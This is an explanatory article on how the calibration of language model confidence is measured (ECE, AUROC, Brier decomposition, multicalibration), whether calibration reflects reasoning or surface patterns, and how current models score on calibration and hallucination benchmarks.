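# Calibration of language model confidence, and whether it depends on modelling reasons or on surface patterns

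## What calibration is and how it is measured

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, when a large language model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Users want calibration because models state wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and a trustworthy confidence number would let a doctor or a programmer decide which answers to check. Researchers disagree about what produces calibration where it occurs. Some think the model assesses the grounds for its answer, while others think its confidence follows surface patterns such as the subject of the question. To test either idea, researchers need exact measures of calibration, and they must first decide which of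 several quantities to treat as the model's confidence.

### Four ways to get a confidence

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. According to lecture notes in Bryn Mawr College's *20 LLMs* (2025), the model first computes a probability for each possible next token given the text so far, and the system then samples one token from those probabilities. The system adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Slides from Stanford give the example of answering who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Once the answer includes "Charles", "Darwin" becomes the most probable next word.

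The model's probabilities are for tokens, and none of them is simply the chance that its answer is right. The most direct measure of confidence still uses them. This measure, *token confidence*, is the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the probability of the single answer token, which works well for "Yes" or "No". Longer answers are harder to measure because the model can divide its probability among different wordings of the same answer. If it puts 50% on "Charles Darwin", 30% on "Darwin" and 15% on "It was Darwin", it gives Darwin 95% in total, but the wording it produces has a probability of at most 50%. For this reason, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, gave their models lettered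 options and measured the probability of each letter.

*Sampling confidence* accounts for paraphrase by asking a model the same question many times, grouping the answers by meaning and taking the share in the largest group. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which a second language model sorts into one group. If eight out of ten answers fall in that group, the confidence is 80%. Generating ten answers takes ten times as much computation as generating one.

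*Stated confidence* is the number or hedging phrase a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, used ten levels that each paired a phrase with a numerical range, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". If the model gives only words, the researcher has to choose the numbers they stand for. Stated confidence is easy to collect, even from models that a company offers only through a chat window, but it is generated text and need not agree with the model's token probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that asking for a number can give better calibration than raw token probabilities in models further trained on human feedback, but that the result also varies with the wording of the request, so the prompt can change which signal looks better.

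A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes on its way to an output), rather than its text, to predict whether the answer is right. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, built probes for Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model that predicts news events. They tried all 36 of its layers and chose layer 21, training only the probe and leaving the forecasting model unchanged. A probe requires access to the model's activations and, for training, answers already marked right or wrong. Because a probe is also a trained model, its success reflects both what the activations contain and what the probe learned from the marked answers.

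### Can I answer this, or is this answer right?

Confidence measured before a model answers estimates whether it will answer correctly, while confidence measured afterwards estimates whether a particular answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues measured both. For P(True), they showed the model a proposed answer and read the probability it gave to the answer being true. For P(IK), short for "I know", they trained an extra output on the model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls these approaches answer-first and confidence-first. The paper's own model gives its confidence after about ten tokens, early enough to pass a hard question to a stronger system.

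Confidence can refer to a model's chance of answering a question correctly or to whether a particular answer is correct. These can differ even for a perfect judge, because generation involves chance. If a model gets a question right in seven out of ten attempts, the correct confidence before it answers is 70%. Once it has answered, a perfect judge would give that answer 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the first target capability calibration and the second response calibration. To show how much the choice can matter, they predicted whether the model Qwen3-8B would succeed at least once in 64 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. Predictions based on perfect knowledge of whether one sampled answer was right had a mean squared error of 0.15, compared with 0.0005 for predictions based on perfect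 knowledge of the model's success rate on each problem.

A model can state its confidence before or after it answers, and researchers can read a probe at the end of the question or at the end of the answer, so the choice among the four signals does not always determine the timing. Sampling confidence requires answers but describes the whole spread of them, so researchers cannot simply assign its value to each of two different answers to the same question.

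### The measures, on one example

Write *p* for the confidence attached to an answer and *y* for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The definition of perfect calibration in Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, then comes down to

$$P(y = 1 \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be right. No finite test can check this at every confidence level, since there may be a single answer with confidence 0.813 and none at 0.814. Researchers therefore usually group answers into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the fraction of answers that are right.

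Three hypothetical models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A gives every answer 60% confidence. Model B gives 90% confidence to 50 of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. Model C sorts its answers into the same two groups as Model B but gives 95% confidence to the first group and 70% to the second.

A *reliability diagram* plots the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence in that bin. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Model A has one point, at 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, and Model B has two, both on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. Both of Model C's points are below it, one slightly (95% confidence, 90% accuracy) and one by a wide margin (70% confidence, 30% accuracy). As Guo and colleagues point out, the basic diagram does not show how many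 answers each point represents, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few.

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, boils the diagram down to a number. It averages the vertical distances from the diagonal, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin *b*, *N* is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Models A and B have an ECE of 0. Model C's is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.225. The absolute value removes the sign of the error, so *ConfidenceBench* (2026) adds a signed calibration gap, the average of *p* − *y*, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. For model C it is +0.225.

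By ECE, then, A and B are equally good, which no user would accept. Someone with time to check 50 answers would take B's 30% group and catch 35 of the 40 mistakes. With A there is nothing to go on, and a random 50 would contain about 20. What B has and A lacks is *discrimination*: its right answers tend to get higher confidence than its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple reading. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

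$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

For model B there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 such pairs. In 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, the right answer is in the 90% group and the wrong one is in the 30% group. In another 750, both answers have the same confidence, and each of these ties counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81. For model A all pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. Model C also scores 0.81, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, which is the same for B and C.

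The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, covers both properties at once. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer given at 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.01, and a wrong one 0.81. Model A scores 0.24, model B 0.15 and model C about 0.23. Squaring the error also lets us state precisely how the two questions in the last section differ. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected Brier score against single answers equals the score against the model's true success rate plus the variance of correctness. For a question that a model gets right seven times in ten, that variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A confidence of 70% therefore matches the model's success rate exactly but still has an expected score of 0.21 against a single answer.

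### Taking the Brier score apart

Model C has a slightly better Brier score than model A, even though C is badly overconfident and A is perfectly calibrated. Murphy's decomposition of the score explains why. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) credits Allan Murphy with the first such decomposition, in 1973.

The derivation in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) takes two steps. Look first at all the answers with one particular confidence. Their average squared error is the squared gap between that confidence and their actual accuracy, plus the variance of the outcomes among them. Then apply the law of total variance: the average variance within groups equals the overall variance minus the variance between the groups' accuracies. With bins, and with $\bar{y}$ for overall accuracy, the result is

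$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \tfrac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_b \tfrac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

Uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are right. Resolution, which lowers the score, grows as the confidence groups differ more in accuracy. Calibration error, which many papers call reliability, is similar to ECE but squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group.

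| Model | Confidence given | ECE | AUROC | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% throughout | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% / 30% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.15 |
| C | 95% / 70% | 0.225 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.231 |

Good resolution lowers Model C's Brier score by 0.09, but overconfidence raises it by nearly as much. The overconfidence is easy to correct by replacing 95% with 90% and 70% with 30%, which makes C the same as B. No such relabelling helps A, which has only one label. A falling Brier score therefore doesn't prove better calibration, as *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) also notes, since resolution may have risen instead.

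Real signals can differ in the same way as the imaginary signals B and C, though by less. On 3,020 forecasts by Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Sarfati and colleagues found almost the same AUROC, about 0.76, for their probe and for the model's stated confidence, but the probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% came true 70% of the time.

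*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) describes something close to model A. It compares confidence signals on 842 questions, using small models from the Qwen2.5 family. Stated confidence had a better ECE than sampling confidence (0.037 against 0.070), but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The models got about 28% of these questions right, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and test, stated confidence never rose above 50%. It stayed close to the average, which kept its calibration error small. These figures were calculated after recalibration, an adjustment fitted on marked answers, which probably explains much of this result. In the wider study, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher when the researchers asked for a whole number from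 0 to 100.

In all such tables, the binned formula is nearly exact only if confidence barely varies within each bin. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the three terms matched a probe's Brier score to within 0.001 but differed from that of stated confidence by 0.003 to 0.006. An error of that size matters little when two methods differ by 0.09, but more when their scores are nearly equal.

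### Where ECE misleads

ECE depends on the choice of bins, which the definition of calibration doesn't specify. Suppose model B gives its better group 65% confidence, which is 25 points too low, and its worse group 55%, which is 25 points too high. Ten equal bins separate the groups, and ECE is 0.25. Two equal bins put them together, so average confidence and average accuracy are both 60%, and ECE is 0. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) describe this cancelling in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, and also warn that many narrow bins may each hold too few answers to give a stable accuracy. They add that most neural network predictions fall near the top of the confidence scale, so one or two bins determine the score.

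Stated confidence makes the crowding worse, because models tend to give round numbers. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2 mostly gave values such as 90, 95 and 100 on a broad test of academic knowledge, and its ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between ten and twenty bins. Changing the type of bin can affect ECE more. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared fifteen bins of equal width with bins holding equal numbers of answers. Switching from the first type to the second raised the median ECE of Claude Fable 5.1 from 0.073 to 0.123 and that of Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.075 to 0.156. The median ECE of Jev, a model whose confidence varies almost continuously, barely changed, from 0.157 to 0.154. Sonnet 5's ECE was therefore about half of Jev's with equal-width bins, but about the same as Jev's with equal-count bins.

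Large calibration errors remain large when the number of bins changes. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), the ECE of a LLaMA-3 model in languages other than English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% for any number of bins from 10 to 25. Small differences between good models need more care, as do comparisons across papers, because papers define bins differently. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use bins of equal count. Nixon and colleagues recommend equal counts because they found that rankings of methods were then more stable when the number of bins changed (a mean rank correlation of 0.59, against 0.37 for equal widths). *ConfidenceBench* also reports a smoothed version of ECE that has no bin edges.

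A second weakness of ECE is that it depends on how hard the test is. Suppose a model always gives 99% confidence. On an easy test where it gets 97% right, its ECE is 0.02, which looks excellent. On a hard test where it gets 40% right, its ECE is 0.59. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that high accuracy can make calibration look better in this way. Brier scores from tests of different difficulty are not directly comparable either, because the score's uncertainty term is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and only 0.03 at 97%. Calibration scores can also mislead when accuracy is very low. *Beyond the Final Layer* describes a model whose performance in Chinese had collapsed. Its uniformly low confidence on mostly wrong answers gave it a good Brier score but a poor ECE. The paper advises against interpreting calibration figures when accuracy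 is no better than chance.

### Deciding which answers are right

Every formula above takes *y* as given. That is reasonable for a multiple-choice test, but a free-form answer needs a grader. Sarfati and colleagues give the example of a program that compares strings, which will reject "the FBI" if the answer key has "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Like Yoon and colleagues, they had another language model decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

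Grading mistakes distort calibration figures. If a grader wrongly rejects five of the 45 right answers in model B's 90% group, the measured accuracy there drops to 80% and B's ECE rises from 0 to 0.05, even though B has not changed. Ghosh and colleagues had people recheck 200 automatic grades and found 195 correct. The other five all came from the grader for symbolic mathematics, which had marked correct answers wrong because of their formatting. Errors in this direction make a model look more overconfident than it is.

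Multiple-choice questions avoid the need for the grader, but the options themselves provide information about whether an answer is right. Yoon and colleagues noticed this when some models that do no lengthy reasoning before answering got surprisingly high AUROCs. These models tended to give 95% confidence when the answer they had reached was among the options, and to pick the nearest option and give 85% when it was not. Both figures were overconfident, but the missing option had signalled that something was wrong, which an open question would not have done.

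## Whether calibration in itself requires knowing why an answer is right

Model A in the last section gave every answer 60% confidence, got 60% right and had no calibration error. A model could match this using only its overall accuracy, with no information about any particular question. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses this constant forecaster to argue that calibration alone is too weak a standard. The example is also the simplest argument that calibration does not require knowing why an answer is right.

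Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of events while knowing nothing about what produces them. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to know the base rate in advance. The base rate can also change, whereas a fixed forecast of 60% would be wrong if the questions got harder.

### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game. Each day the forecaster announces a chance of rain, and an opponent who remembers every earlier forecast decides whether it rains. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, an opponent who knows the rule can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so that every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. The forecaster can prevent this by choosing partly at random. The opponent may then know the odds of each forecast, but not which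 one she will pick today. Foster and Vohra proved that she can then bring her forecasts as close as she likes to the actual frequencies, whatever the opponent does.

*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that many journals rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true", and gives a short proof. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, and so knows the real probability of rain each day. She can then announce that probability, rounded to the nearest 10%. On the days when she says 70%, the real chance is between 65% and 75%, and over enough days the share of rainy ones will be close to that range. So she has a good reply to every strategy the opponent could use.

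Hart's proof uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for two-player games with finitely many strategies. The theorem implies that if a player has a good reply to each of her opponent's strategies, she also has a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of them, without knowing which one she faces. Rounding the forecasts and fixing the number of days makes the game finite, so the theorem applies. Hart shows that *N*³ days are enough to guarantee an expected error of at most 1/*N*, which means 1,000 days for an error of 10 percentage points and 8,000 days for 5.

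This proof shows that a strategy exists but doesn't construct one. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give one that a person could run with pencil and paper. For each forecast, the forecaster records the number of rainy days minus the number the forecast implied. Suppose she has forecast 60% on 50 days and it rained on 33 of them. The forecast implied 30, so the gap is +3. She has also forecast 70% on 40 days, with rain on 27 where the forecast implied 28, so that gap is −1. For tomorrow she picks 60% with probability 1/4 and 70% with probability 3/4, in inverse proportion to the sizes of the gaps. Rain would widen the first gap or narrow the second, and a dry day would do the opposite. With these odds the two effects almost cancel on average, whether or not it rains, so her record hardly gets worse. She can always find either a forecast with no gap or two neighbouring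 forecasts where the lower has a positive gap and the higher a negative one, because 0% can only turn out too low and 100% too high.

The forecaster never looks at a barometer. Foster and Hart suggest that "backcasting" would be a better name than "forecasting", because the method makes up for errors in the past record and doesn't predict anything.

The method needs to see the outcome after every forecast. A language model usually doesn't get this feedback once training has finished, so language models are unlikely to work this way. Still, the method shows that calibration over a long run of answers, even to questions chosen by an adversary, is not by itself evidence that the forecaster knows why any of those answers is right.

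Tougher tests of the track record do not easily solve the problem. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a survey of the field, describes a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that reach a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts. If such a test reliably passes forecasters who know the true probabilities, someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can pass it just as reliably. The survey also describes ways to avoid this result. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which may be computationally infeasible. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple comparison of their records can identify which one. Comparisons are also more practical for language models, because a researcher can give two models the same questions.

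### What users need beyond calibration

Calibration has some use even when the forecaster doesn't know why an answer is right. Foster and Hart imagine a traveller arriving in a strange city. If the local forecasts are calibrated, she can apply her own rule, such as taking an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 70%, without learning how the locals interpret the forecasts. But if the forecast is 50% every day, she will make the same choice every day.

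Such a forecast, like model A's, has no discrimination. Anyone can achieve calibration, and Foster and Hart (2026) argue in *Proper Calibeating* that a forecaster's expertise is in "refinement", the Brier score's uncertainty minus its resolution.

Users also need calibration within the groups of questions they care about. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about common drugs and 100 about rare ones, all with 75% confidence. It gets 95 right on common drugs and 55 right on rare ones. Its overall accuracy is 75%, so its ECE is 0. But it is 20 points underconfident about common drugs and 20 points overconfident about rare ones, and a pharmacist who mostly looks up rare drugs will get wrong answers nearly half the time.

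*Multicalibration* rules this out. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced it as a standard of fairness for decisions such as lending. A bank could give everyone in a poor district the district's average chance of repaying a loan. Its predictions would be calibrated there, and it would still turn away the reliable borrowers. Multicalibration therefore requires calibration in every group *S* from a chosen collection, to within a tolerance α:

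$$\bigl|\,P(y = 1 \mid \text{confidence} = p,\; S) - p\,\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every group } S \text{ and every } p$$

(The full definition exempts confidence levels that too few cases share.) The groups can overlap, so a question about a rare drug for a child counts in both the rare-drug group and the children's group, and confidence has to match accuracy in each.

A simple algorithm can reach this standard. It finds a group and a confidence level where confidence and accuracy differ by more than the tolerance, moves those confidences towards the accuracy, and repeats until no such mismatch remains. In the drug example, two corrections change the confidence from 75% to 95% for common drugs and to 55% for rare ones, which lowers the Brier score from 0.1875 to 0.1475.

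Real models have hidden errors of this kind. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that, at the same confidence, language models tended to be right more often about well-known people and things than about obscure ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, searched for such groups without naming them beforehand. They trained a small network to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together, then averaged the errors in each neighbourhood. They tested twelve base models (models trained only to predict text) on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the worse of the overconfident and underconfident regions had a calibration error at least 0.06 above the overall figure. On average, these regions held 41% of the test examples.

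Multicalibration does not require reasons in the drug example, where a table with two rows is enough. It becomes more demanding as the groups get narrower. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) point out in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* that if every case has its own group, the confidence for each case must equal its true probability. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that no small sample of labelled examples contains enough information for that. So the reply to Foster and Vohra is a matter of degree. The finer the groups, the more a model's confidence has to depend on whatever separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which might be a reason or something as shallow as the length of the answer.

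A table of past accuracies by subject also fails when the subject is new, because it has no row for it. If the model with 75% confidence moves on to veterinary drugs and gets 40% right, it is 35 points overconfident. Foster and Vohra's forecaster would recover, but only after someone had marked a long run of veterinary answers. The table also fails when there is new evidence about a particular answer. If a user pastes in a trial report that contradicts the model's answer, the chance that the answer is right drops, but the table still gives the same confidence because the subject hasn't changed.

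### What "modelling reasons" can mean

People who think that models assess the grounds for their answers could mean at least three things, and each is testable.

Modelling reasons could mean that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question. A researcher can test this by keeping the question fixed and swapping the answer. If the model does evaluate the fit, it should be more confident in "Canberra" as the capital of Australia than in "Sydney", even though the subject, format and length of the answer are about the same.

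Confidence may also respond to evidence in the prompt. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), the model's confidence rose with the strength of the evidence and was lower when information was missing. It was also about five points higher on correct answers than on incorrect ones, after adjusting for evidence strength, evidence quality and prompt format. The model could produce this gap by evaluating its answers, but the gap could also come from some other visible difference between easy and hard cases that the adjustment missed. Changing only the prompt's format moved confidence by about three points, even though the format had no bearing on the answer.

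Matta and colleagues built a stricter test from two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Telling the model who the director was can only make the question easier. Yet when they supplied the answer to the first step, a Qwen model's sampling confidence fell on 31% of questions. They took only 16 samples per question, so chance may explain some of the falls. The result is still evidence against treating sampling confidence as a consistent estimate of the probability of being right.

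The third possible meaning is privileged knowledge, information about the model's correctness in its own internal states that no other model can recover. This can occur separately from the other two, though the three are easily confused. A teacher marking an exam, for example, evaluates a pupil's answers without access to the pupil's mind. A model might also have privileged knowledge without evaluating its answer. On the "first-order" account set out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence is just a readout of the token probabilities that produced the answer.

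The rival explanation is that confidence follows surface patterns. These include features of the question, such as its subject, its format and how hard such questions usually are, and features of the output, such as its length, wording and hedges. An outside observer could learn from graded examples that models do badly on obscure dates, or that answers beginning with "I think" are often wrong, without knowing any history. A fair test of this explanation has to limit the observer to these features, because a strong model that reads the question and answer may solve the problem itself. Its success would then show that an outside observer can evaluate the answer, but not that surface patterns are enough.

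### Where the views predict different results

If a model has privileged knowledge, it should be better at judging its own answers than another model with the same outside information. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) makes this part of its definition of introspection. The usual test, described in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), is to train two models on identical data about the first model's behaviour and compare their predictions. The surface view predicts that they will do equally well. If the first model did better, that would be hard to explain on the surface view, but equal results wouldn't rule out answer evaluation, since both models might be evaluating the answers equally well.

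If confidence comes from evaluating the answer, it should also change when the answer goes from right to wrong, and stay the same when only the wording changes. If confidence depends on output features, the reverse should happen. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tests for both properties. Researchers need both tests, because a model like Model A would pass a test of stability alone. Matta and colleagues, for example, found that rephrasing a question barely changed the model's stated confidence, but only because it was nearly always close to 100%.

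The views also differ over written reasoning, the working that many models produce before they answer. Inserting a faulty step while keeping the text's length and assured tone should lower confidence if it rests on the argument, but not if it rests on output features such as length and tone. Better calibration after written reasoning is consistent with both views, because reasoning also has informative surface features. Fedorova and colleagues examined computer-security answers that a predictor already calibrated by topic had given 70–80% confidence, and 74.7% of these were right. Where the model's reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest, although average confidence was almost the same. Across four benchmarks, adding groups based on such features lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with topic groups alone. The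 method does not require anyone to check whether the reasoning is valid.

Finally, testing a model on subjects outside its training can help show whether it has learned to evaluate answers or only which subjects it is bad at, because only the ability to evaluate answers should transfer. Discrimination is a better measure of this transfer than calibration error. A model trained on history might still rank its chemistry answers well but give confidences that are too high for all of them, because chemistry is harder for it. Successful transfer would rule out the possibility that the model relies only on knowing its weak subjects. But it could still be relying on hedges and answer length, which could also carry over to new subjects, so a good transfer test has to control for them.

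The view that calibration is a by-product of learning to predict text is about how calibration arises in training, and it is compatible with either of the other two views. Its most distinctive prediction is that training the model further towards a different goal can worsen its calibration even while its answers improve.

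## How well language models' confidence matches their accuracy

Language models' calibration varies widely between tests. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* reports a median expected calibration error (ECE) of 7 or 12 percentage points, depending on the type of bin, for Claude Fable 5.1, a model Anthropic released in September 2026. On a much harder test, leading models from early 2026 had calibration errors of nearly 50 points.

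### Confidence on very hard questions

That test is *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of subjects. The model answers each question and states its confidence. Scale AI, which publishes the results, then calculates a root-mean-square calibration error. Like ECE, this compares confidence with accuracy in bins, but it squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root. Large gaps therefore count for more, and the result is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins.

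The table gives results from 18 February 2026. For comparison, its last column shows roughly the error a model with the same accuracy would have if it always claimed 100% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) | Error if always certain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 34.4 | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 68 |
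| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 94 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5 | 77 | 95 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 96 |

Much of the apparent improvement in calibration from the bottom of the table to the top comes from higher accuracy. Gemini's error is 33 points lower than Llama's, but its yardstick is 40 points lower, so Gemini did little better than a model certain of everything. Accuracy accounts for less of the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro. Opus was less accurate than Gemini but had a smaller error. Opus's average confidence was at most about 80%, because average overconfidence cannot exceed the calibration error.

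Even 46 points is a very large error, though the test probably exaggerates it somewhat. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the test's team partly replicated this finding. When the answer key is wrong, a model that is confident and right looks overconfident. The organisers also screened out questions that leading models of the time could answer, which favours questions that mislead models.

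The table does not cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, because they came out after February 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a less formal judgement that bears on Fable 5.2. It quotes the system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) on an exercise in which expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", because it overrated how new a minor variation on existing work was. This is calibration only in a loose sense, since there were no probabilities to compare with outcomes, but the error is again towards overconfidence.

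### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Newer models do have scores on a related quantity, which is how often they guess. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Models answer from memory, without web search, and a grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or an abstention. The company's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model did not get right:

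$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{abstentions}}$$

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The GPT and Claude models ran at maximum effort, while Gemini 4 Carbon ran at high effort. Claude Fable 5.1 seems to guess more than any of them. It attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right, which leaves about 26% wrong and 7% unanswered, a rate of about 80% (26 out of 33).

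These rates do not measure calibration. Suppose two models each have a 30% chance of being right on every one of 100 questions, and both would state their confidence as 30% if asked. One guesses every time and gets 30 right, so its hallucination rate is 100%. The other abstains every time, so its rate is 0%. The two models have the same knowledge and the same confidence, and differ only in how sure they must be before they answer.

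The main AA-Omniscience score depends on the same choice. It adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer and gives nothing for an abstention. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above one half. A perfectly calibrated model maximizing its score would therefore answer at 60% confidence, and 40% of those answers would be wrong. To get a hallucination rate as low as Gemini 4 Argon's, a model must either be very good at separating questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, or abstain from many it could have answered correctly, and the rate alone does not show which.

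Claude models have leaned towards answering rather than abstaining. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 came first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but fifteenth for avoiding hallucination. It still had the highest overall score, 40, seven points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed this mainly to accuracy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score on the public questions was 0.57 per question, slightly below Mythos 5's but within the margin of error, which means that about half of the extra answers were right.

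Developers can measure hallucination rates on quite different material. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) examines hallucinations in cases that users had flagged. The 4.2% is therefore not comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%, which is a percentage of only the questions the model failed.

### Tests with a known probability

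On an ordinary test an answer is right or wrong, so it takes many answers to find out whether 70% was the correct confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, got round this by asking about age at death. Their prompt gives a person's sex, an age that the person has already reached and a margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within the margin. US Social Security life tables then supply the actual probability:

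$$P(\text{within } r \text{ years of } k) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

Here *k* is the guessed age and *r* is the margin. $S_i$ is the chance that someone of that sex who has reached the given age lives to age *i*, and $q_i$ is the chance of then dying at that age. The formula also gives the highest chance any guess has of being right, so the researchers know exactly how hard each question is. The best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time on average.

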